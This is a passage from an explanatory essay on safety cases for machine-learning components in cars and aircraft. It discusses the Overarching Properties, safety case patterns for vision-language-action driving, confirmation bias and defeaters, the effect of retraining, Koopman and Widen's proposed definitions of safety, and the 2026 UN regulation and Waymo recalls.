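An indicator is only as reliable as the method used to detect violations. If staff review a recording only when the radar has detected something, they won't count a person the radar missed. A low count could then mean that such encounters are rare or that the car seldom detects them. The carmaker can reduce this uncertainty by also reviewing a random sample of recordings.

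Indicators also can't show whether the developer's definition of acceptable risk was reasonable. If a carmaker accepted a collision rate twice that of human drivers, its cars could stay within every threshold and still be more dangerous than the drivers they replaced.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

In aviation, the FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as an alternative way to approve software that existing standards don't suit. The developer doesn't have to follow a prescribed process but has to argue that the product has three properties. For the ground spoilers, they would mean:

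- **Intent.** The written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want, such as panels that rise only after touchdown.
- **Correctness.** The software meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity.** Anything in the software that the requirements don't call for, such as a leftover test routine, has no unacceptable effect.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply these properties to neural networks in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored study. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance and angle relative to the centreline. The flight management system compares the estimates and steers the aircraft. A failure could be catastrophic, so Paul and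 colleagues assign the system to level A, which EASA and the draft ED-324 currently exclude.

The network is small and receives images of only 8 by 16 pixels. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 images from a flight simulator. On test images, its combined squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night.

To argue for intent, the developer has to show that the requirements are right and that the training data suit the operating conditions. To argue for correctness, the developer has to show that the network meets its requirements on data the development team hasn't used, both after training and after installation on the aircraft. Innocuity is harder to show. Paul and colleagues ask safety engineers to identify every way the component could contribute to a hazard and write a requirement to mitigate each one.

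The engineers count a wrong estimate as a failure condition if it could contribute to a hazard, even when occasional mistakes are normal for the model, so they don't have to decide whether the network contains a fault. The requirement that handles the mistake may also apply to a different part of the aircraft. In the example, the flight management system has to announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

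### Is innocuity better than traceability?

Engineers can't match a neural network's weights to requirements, so they can't use traceability to find unspecified behaviour in it. The original definition of innocuity has the same problem, because it also refers to parts of the implementation. Paul and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at what the component could do to the aircraft.

This is a better way to think about unspecified behaviour, but it makes it harder to know when the work is finished. A reviewer can confirm that every line of a conventional program has a requirement, but has no similar way to confirm that a list of harmful behaviours is complete. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems.

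The redundancy example has a gap. If darkness causes the same error in all three networks, they will give the same wrong position and the flight management system won't announce a failure. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a simple notional example, so it isn't a proposed design, but a real applicant would have to find and close gaps like this one.

Engineers depend less on a complete list when a component has only a few outputs and another part of the system can limit their effects. A limit on how sharply the aircraft may turn would apply to every wrong estimate, whatever its cause. It wouldn't stop a slow drift off the runway, and the aircraft would need an independent measurement of its position to detect that. Innocuity arguments are therefore most convincing when a runtime monitor could limit the effects of many of the component's errors.

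The study provides the structure of an argument but not the evidence to complete it. It leaves open questions such as how to test whether data are representative and how to assign a failure probability to a network.

### Patterns for newer kinds of AI

Some recent driving systems use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and plain-language instructions into driving commands. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when a child is behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting suitable ones, since a car that refused every instruction might never reach its destination.

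Yu and colleagues extend the usual road-vehicle hazard analysis to include safe events, which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. They apply the method to SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator using a camera. The analysis covers nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, and the safety case divides its claims by situation too.

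This division makes the argument manageable, but a passenger could word an instruction in any number of ways. A car that rejects "reverse now" might still obey "go back a bit, I dropped my phone". Evidence for a claim about reversing therefore has to cover many wordings as well as many positions of the child.

Lee and colleagues offer more general templates. They classify claims, arguments and evidence, and show how to combine them for problems that conventional safety cases seldom have, such as capabilities that developers discover only after training. When nobody can define the right answer, a developer may have to use a comparative argument. For example, the developer might claim that a car has no more collisions than human drivers on the same roads. Lee and colleagues point out that the system used for comparison may never have been certified. Their case study is a government system for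 evaluating tenders, so it provides little evidence about how well the templates would work for vehicles.

### Does the structure hide weak evidence?

A team writing a safety case sets out to support a conclusion, which invites confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson raised this objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification. Bloomfield and Rushby, who support safety cases, call the bias "a natural concern" in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), because the team is "engaged in building a case to support the system".

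Yu and colleagues' proposed procedure illustrates the risk. For each claim at the bottom of the argument, the analyst must find suitable evidence in the system's documents. Analysts can revise a pattern if they notice a weakness, but no step requires them to look for evidence against the claim. The argument's structure can also make weak evidence look adequate. In the delivery vehicle example, each requirement had a test result beside it, even though the requirement for unsafe zones was a limit and the result was an average.

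Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or an argument, as part of the case. They also recommend writing a countercase arguing for the opposite of the main claim. A team writing one for the pedestrian detector would try to show that collisions will be common, and would probably start by looking for people unlike the three in the test images. External reviewers can do this too, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that these reviewers usually take part only occasionally and near the end.

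According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies this method to the most advanced AI models, every claim above an unresolved doubt, or defeater, counts as unsupported. In the carmaker's fragment, the doubt about the test images would leave all three claims unsupported. The carmaker could refute the doubt with tests on real people, change the system, or openly accept the doubt as residual.

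Some engineers measure progress by counting the doubts they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that a team has resolved nine of its ten recorded doubts. The count is easy to inflate. If the carmaker has resolved one doubt but not the one about the test images, its score is 1|2. It can raise that to 9|10 by recording and resolving eight trivial doubts, such as whether someone copied the image files correctly.

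*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single measurement can express confidence. They consider the strength of the positive case, the search for doubts, and the doubts that remain. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Bloomfield and colleagues expect the final judgement in many situations to be a word such as "adequate" rather than a number. They list personal bias as a possible defeater.

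These methods make it harder to hide a known weakness and give an assessor a list of objections to start from. They can't reveal a doubt nobody thought of, and the team seeking approval may also decide which residual doubts are acceptable. An independent countercase helps with both problems, although it adds to the cost.

### What retraining does to an approved argument

Suppose the carmaker retrains its detector with more pictures of people in wheelchairs. The old version missed the pedestrian in 500 of the 10,000 test images, and the new one misses 400. It may have corrected 250 of the old mistakes and made 150 new ones. In that case the error rate has fallen, but the detector now misses some pedestrians it used to find, and nobody can predict which ones from a list of changed weights.

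Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. Retraining also affects earlier parts of the argument:

| Part of the safety case | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards and system requirements | Still valid if the car and its use haven't changed |
| Data requirements | Still valid, but the developer has to check the new data against them |
| Test results and proofs | Valid only for the old weights |
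| Verification data | Reusable only if the developers haven't seen or trained on them |
| Results from the road | Evidence about the old version |

Losing road evidence is especially damaging to claims of very low failure rates. A fleet that took ten months to complete 300,000 approaches without a false alarm would, strictly, have to start again with a new version. The old record may still justify some confidence in the development process, but the developer can't simply add the two versions' approaches together.

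Verification data also lose their value with use. If the verification team reports that the detector misses children at dusk, the developers will add more images of children at dusk to the training data. The next test on the same verification images will then be easier to pass, so the team needs new examples to find out whether the detector has improved generally.

An approved argument can need revision even when nobody retrains the model. Paterson and colleagues describe a case where the car's computer uses a simpler software library that stores the weights less precisely, so the team has to repeat its verification on that hardware. They also describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its use revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed, so the team had to reconsider that analysis. The system had classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue.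 As with Smith and colleagues' hazard contribution modes, a correct output was part of the hazard.

The developer can plan for these changes only if it controls the model. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications rely on models from other companies, which may update them without notice. The application's owner then can't freeze the version it assessed. Its safety case may refer to a model the application no longer uses, and the owner may find out only when the application starts to behave differently.

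## Should safety itself be redefined?

Under UL 4600, the people who write a safety case also define the acceptable risk in it. In 2024 Koopman and Widen proposed a different meaning for "acceptable", along with new definitions of risk, loss and safety case. They argue that the existing standards rely on a human driver for much of a vehicle's safety, so the standards' definitions don't fit vehicles that nobody is driving.

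### Safety as a set of constraints

Engineers usually treat safety as reducing risk until it is low enough. Koopman and Widen would call a system acceptably safe if it meets a set of constraints, one of which is normally sufficient risk reduction. They advise against using "safe" on its own and prefer "has acceptable safety".

| Term | Proposed meaning | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety constraint | A limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system | New term |
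| Acceptable | Meets all safety constraints, as the safety case shows | UL 4600 refers only to the overall risk |
| Risk | The probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to stakeholders | Includes patterns, and replaces severity with importance |
| Loss | Any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and "negative societal externalities" | Includes indirect costs to other people |
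| Safety case | A sound argument, with evidence, that safety engineering has ensured that the system meets a comprehensive set of constraints | No longer limited to a stated environment |

A constraint can be a number, such as a maximum collision rate, or a rule, such as coming to a full stop at every stop sign. It can also be an existing criterion, such as the absence of unreasonable risk, so developers could keep most of their current methods.

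A small loss can be serious if it keeps happening to the same people. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of them were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with one of the highest emergency call volumes in the country. An engineer who rated each delay separately might give every one a low severity and miss the pattern.

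### Four jobs the driver used to do

Koopman and Widen identify four gaps in the existing definitions. Each concerns something that designers used to leave to the driver.

Public roads are an open world, meaning developers can't list everything a car will meet there. One robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked its front half, ignored its back half and hit the bus from behind. Koopman and Widen expect cars to keep meeting unforeseen situations after release, so their definition of safety engineering covers the system's whole life and includes feedback from the field.

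**Self-enforced limits.** A traditional safety case applies to a stated environment, and a pilot or driver is responsible for staying within it. Koopman and Widen describe a driving automation system involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. Across these crashes, the system didn't enforce its own operating limits and did too little to keep drivers attentive. The recall addressed this pattern of losses instead of one reproducible defect. Under the new definition, the developer has to argue that the vehicle remains acceptably safe even when a sudden storm takes it outside its operational design domain (ODD).

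Cars share the road with firefighters, police and construction crews in an ad hoc system of systems, a combination that nobody designed. A robotaxi that is unsure what to do may stop in its lane, which reduces its own risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen use San Francisco's reports of interference as their main example, although no one definitively showed that any of those incidents had harmed a person. They suggest rules such as leaving the travel lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software has estimated. They don't expect a developer to analyse the whole city.

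**Legal and ethical limits.** One carmaker programmed its system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and later recalled it. Suppose a study found that rolling stops prevented enough rear-end collisions to make the roads safer overall. Koopman and Widen think people would still consider the risk unreasonable because the system would be programmed to break traffic law.

These incidents are good evidence that the four problems exist, but they don't show how common the problems are. They also aren't a comparison with human driving, and Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people make all the same mistakes.

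### The Cruise crash

The most serious robotaxi incident in the paper involved a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco in October 2023. According to Koopman and Widen, who cite National Public Radio, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian. After stopping, it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The pedestrian was left pinned almost entirely under the rear of the vehicle.

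Cruise tried to portray the crash as a freak event no one could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen reply that a vehicle that has just hit someone shouldn't move until it has located them. They add that the robotaxi could arguably have driven more defensively and perhaps avoided the first impact.

The existing definitions can describe this crash. Under ISO 21448, pulling over was hazardous behaviour, losing track of the pedestrian was a functional insufficiency, and the person under the car was the triggering condition. The pedestrian's physical injury counts as harm in every road-vehicle standard. Cruise needed a better hazard analysis, but not necessarily a wider definition of safety.

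Robotaxis that block fire engines are a better argument for new definitions. A stationary robotaxi may injure nobody near it, while the delay causes harm in a burning building several streets away. An engineer could stretch "hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level" to include this. But Koopman and Widen warn that companies have a strong incentive to choose whichever interpretation makes compliance cheapest, so they want the standard to state its meaning explicitly.

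### Safer than a human driver

Carmakers often use a different test, positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to cause no more harm than human driving. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving proposed it in 2017. Koopman and Widen report in the Safety-Critical Systems eJournal that the German car industry in particular has since treated it as its main guide to acceptable safety. Waymo and Cruise have also used it in public statements.

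Absence of unreasonable risk requires no comparison with human drivers. The assessor asks whether society would tolerate a particular risk. A car that rolls through stop signs could therefore have a positive risk balance and still pose an unreasonable risk. Conversely, each hazard can seem reasonable on its own even though together they cause more deaths than human drivers do. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), looks for defects and patterns of incidents, and historically hasn't considered whether the vehicle is safer overall.

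A fair comparison with human drivers is difficult. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new robotaxi on dry city streets will look good compared with a national average that includes old cars, snow and drunk drivers.

Other safety equipment can also hide the effect of the automation. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over a given distance, and cars with automatic emergency braking have 80. If cars of the second type have 90 crashes when a computer drives them, their maker can claim a 10 per cent improvement over ordinary cars, even though the same cars crash less often with human drivers. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with the feature on than with it off.

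Deaths are also too rare to be a quick measure of safety. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one per 74 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 222 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no worse. When they wrote, each robotaxi company had claimed perhaps one to three million miles. Injuries are more common and provide evidence sooner, but developers who rely on them have to assume that fewer injuries also means fewer deaths. One faulty software update could invalidate that assumption by causing several severe crashes across the fleet at once.

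### Half the deaths, but twice as many pedestrians

Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. The invented figures below show how this could happen in a country with 1,000 road deaths a year.

| People killed each year | Human drivers | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 150 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 850 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

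The system passes a test of positive risk balance based on total deaths, because 500 is less than 1,000. It may or may not pass a test of absence of unreasonable risk, because the result depends on the assessor's view of society's moral concepts. An assessor who applied ISO 26262 one hazard at a time might not add up the deaths.

Under Koopman and Widen's definitions, the result depends on the constraints. Suppose one of them requires that deaths D must not rise in any group g:

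D_g(automated) ≤ D_g(human), for every g

The system fails because 300 is more than 150. The same system would be acceptable if the only constraint were on total deaths. The new definitions therefore protect pedestrians only if someone writes a constraint that protects them.

An analyst could try to get the same result by giving pedestrian deaths more weight. If each one counts as w other deaths, the automated system is worse when:

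300w + 200 > 150w + 850

This requires w to exceed about 4.3. Few regulators would publish a rule that one pedestrian's life is worth more than four other lives, but many might accept a rule that walking must not become more dangerous. This is a good argument for using constraints instead of fitting every concern into one measure of risk.

A constraint can also increase total deaths. If the regulator kept the system off the road, it would save 150 pedestrians a year, but 650 other people would die. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible would reject the constraint. Its supporters can reply that the regulator could instead require changes, such as lower speeds where people are walking, before allowing the system on the road.

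*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez et al., 2024) reports on an April 2024 seminar of 38 specialists, who also concluded that a purely statistical average is likely to be insufficient. They wanted developers to consider risk transfer between groups, negligent driving and specific known hazards too. They also said developers should examine the uncertainty in safety estimates, because a good expected result may come with too high a chance of a bad one. Koopman helped organise the seminar and Widen took part, so its conclusions aren't independent support for their proposal.

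### The case for keeping the existing terms

The FAA wants developers to fit AI into aviation's existing concepts, and would change only those requirements and methods that prove inadequate. It attributes aviation's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and the management of risks in service. Designers, inspectors and accident investigators also depend on a shared vocabulary, and a new meaning of "safety" could make decades of their records harder to compare.

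The FAA also excludes the societal aspects of AI from its roadmap because they are outside its authority. A regulator can't give itself new powers by adopting a broader definition. But existing terms can cover some fairness questions, as in the FAA's example of the pilot-health monitor.

This position is easier to defend for aircraft than for cars. Airliners have trained crews and fly largely under air traffic control, while a robotaxi has to deal with whoever steps into the road. Much of what Koopman and Widen want to add concerns people who have no part in operating the vehicle.

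Researchers at the University of York make a stronger case for keeping the existing terms for road vehicles too. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", although engineers have to supplement them. SACE, York's method for complete autonomous systems, has a stage for operation outside the intended conditions, because the team thinks it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay within them. The developer must also describe how the vehicle will stay safe, which can include giving way to emergency services. York's engineers can therefore address at least two of the four gaps without redefining safety.

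York has a separate process for ethical questions, called SOCA, which covers benefits, harms, human autonomy, fairness and transparency. Its conclusions can influence what counts as acceptably safe, but the ethical argument remains distinct from the engineering one. An engineer can then defend a braking distance without also defending the choice of neighbourhoods for a trial.

In practice, both the York team and Koopman and Widen would ask developers to do much of the same work. The choice of terms matters most when a regulator can act only on safety. If a fleet doubled pedestrian deaths and its developer treated this purely as a problem of social acceptability, the regulator might have no power to intervene.

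### Measurement and policy

Safety may also be harder to measure under a broader definition. Koopman and Widen's examples include robotaxis that attract passengers away from mass transit, which is far safer than travelling by car. Even if the robotaxis were as safe as human drivers, total deaths could rise. Changing the brakes or software would not solve this problem, and a safety engineer at a car company has no authority over bus fares. The definition of loss would thus bring a question of transport policy into the safety case.

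The constraints may also conflict. A fire department might want robotaxis to pull into the cycle lane to let an engine pass, while cyclists might want them never to enter it. The developer has to meet every constraint, but Koopman and Widen don't provide a method for choosing between incompatible ones. UL avoids such disputes in UL 4600, which doesn't set acceptable risk levels or requirements for the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour.

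Koopman and Widen have a good reply to part of this objection, because existing definitions already involve policy. ISO 26262 refers to society's moral concepts without saying who should interpret them, and a written constraint at least makes the choice visible. Many constraints are also easier to test than a low death rate. Engineers can check on a track whether a car yields to a fire engine, but showing that it kills fewer people may take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

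The objection remains convincing for effects such as the decline of mass transit, which the developer can neither test nor control. When constraints conflict, someone needs the authority to decide between them. Koopman and Widen describe an American military standard, MIL-STD-882E, that gives this job to a named risk acceptance authority. A transport regulator could fill that role for robotaxis.

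### The legal test in 2026

Koopman put a draft of the definitions in the public domain on his blog, Safe Autonomy, in April 2024 so that standards committees could adopt them. None of the three standards he and Widen examined includes them, and the current editions all predate the draft. ISO 26262 dates from 2018 and ISO 21448 from 2022, and ANSI's catalogue entry for UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), lists the 2023 edition as the most recent.

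Governments have meanwhile agreed on a different test. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The central principle, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* described it in January, is that the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

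The human comparison is stricter than a positive risk balance based on the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. But the rules don't specify how to make the comparison. Proposed guidance, as summarised in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would allow manufacturers to use data on a population of drivers, rules about good driving behaviour, or both, without presuming that any approach is better.

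This freedom could affect the result for the system that doubled pedestrian deaths. One manufacturer might compare total crash rates and conclude that the system matched a careful driver, while another might examine how a careful driver slows down near pedestrians and find that the system fell short. The authority could still reject the system for posing an unreasonable risk, but it would have to decide for itself what is unreasonable.

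*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation and notes that the regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. The regulation does include general rules for behaviour. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision, and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. Uber's test car in Tempe would have had trouble meeting the second rule, because Uber had designed it not to brake as hard as possible when doing so would only soften an impact.

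The draft UN Regulation also has a paragraph on unreasonable disruption of traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This could apply to a stranded robotaxi even if nobody was hurt. Like Koopman and Widen's proposal, the UN rules therefore require a vehicle to meet several kinds of requirement at once, but they keep the older idea of unreasonable risk.

The effect will vary by country. A UN Regulation doesn't enter into force for countries that object to it or choose not to apply it (United Nations, 2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the global text into its own regulations, though the text may still influence American regulators. In October 2026, NHTSA sent the UN's working group an outline whose potential chapters include emergency responders, work zones and compliance with the laws of different jurisdictions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These topics closely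 match the incidents that Koopman and Widen describe.

China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The standard sets another limit that the vehicle must enforce without a driver's help. If a car asks its user to take over and the user doesn't respond, the system has to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

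### Recalls without a collision

In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that some had driven past ramp closure signs.

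On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo vehicles had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. On Highway 280, a driver filmed another Waymo vehicle trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo emphasised that the incidents at the construction site involved no injuries or collisions. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

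California based its decision on a recurring behaviour, not on a comparison with human drivers. Even if Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, construction workers would still have reason to object to cars entering closed lanes. The recalls concern particular defects, so they don't show whether Waymo's overall crash rate is higher or lower than human drivers'.

A broad definition of hazard, like the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, already covers a car heading towards a road crew. The Waymo case is therefore better evidence against relying only on positive risk balance than for redefining safety. But Koopman and Widen's definition of risk is useful here because it explicitly includes a failure to deal with an emerging pattern. California said the incursions had recurred despite corrective action, which made the November incidents more worrying than the same events would have been in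 June.

### "Safety" in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often use "safety" for a property of the model alone. For image classifiers it may mean robustness to small changes in a picture, and for chatbots it usually means harmless outputs, such as a refusal to explain how to make a bomb. McDermid and colleagues observe that current interest in AI safety has focused on non-physical harms, such as biased decisions, and that physical harm has received less attention outside standards bodies.

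In certification, safety depends on the whole system and how people use it. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that works in either a factory or a retirement home. The hazards differ even if the machine is physically identical, so no test of its model alone could establish that it is safe in both places. The specialists at the 2024 seminar went further and called a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction. They preferred to measure a component's performance against requirements derived from the system's safety.

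Confusing the two meanings of "safe" can cause serious mistakes in an assessment. Suppose the supplier of a language model for a delivery robot reports that 99.5 per cent of its responses were safe. An assessor might take this to mean that 0.5 per cent of commands lead to a dangerous failure. But the supplier may have tested only whether the model refused offensive or criminal requests. The model could score 100 per cent on that test and still send the robot down a flight of stairs. A larger test of the same kind would provide no more evidence about that risk.

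Confusion between safety and security causes a similar problem. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a proposal for clearer Chinese terminology, gives the hypothetical example of a safety case with the claim that every identified hazard of an automated car is mitigated. An attacker could defeat that claim by bypassing the signature check on software updates and changing the thresholds in the perception software. If the review documents describe this only as an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may check whether the hazard analysis is complete but never ask for a threat model. Zhao doesn't measure how often reviewers make this mistake.

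Zhao recommends a separate word, *anbao*, for security, and distinguishes "safe AI" from "safe use of AI". He wants each claim to identify the system, the type of risk and the supporting evidence. The supplier of the delivery robot's model would then report that the model refused 99.5 per cent of harmful requests in a particular test, and the assessor would know to ask for separate evidence about the stairs.
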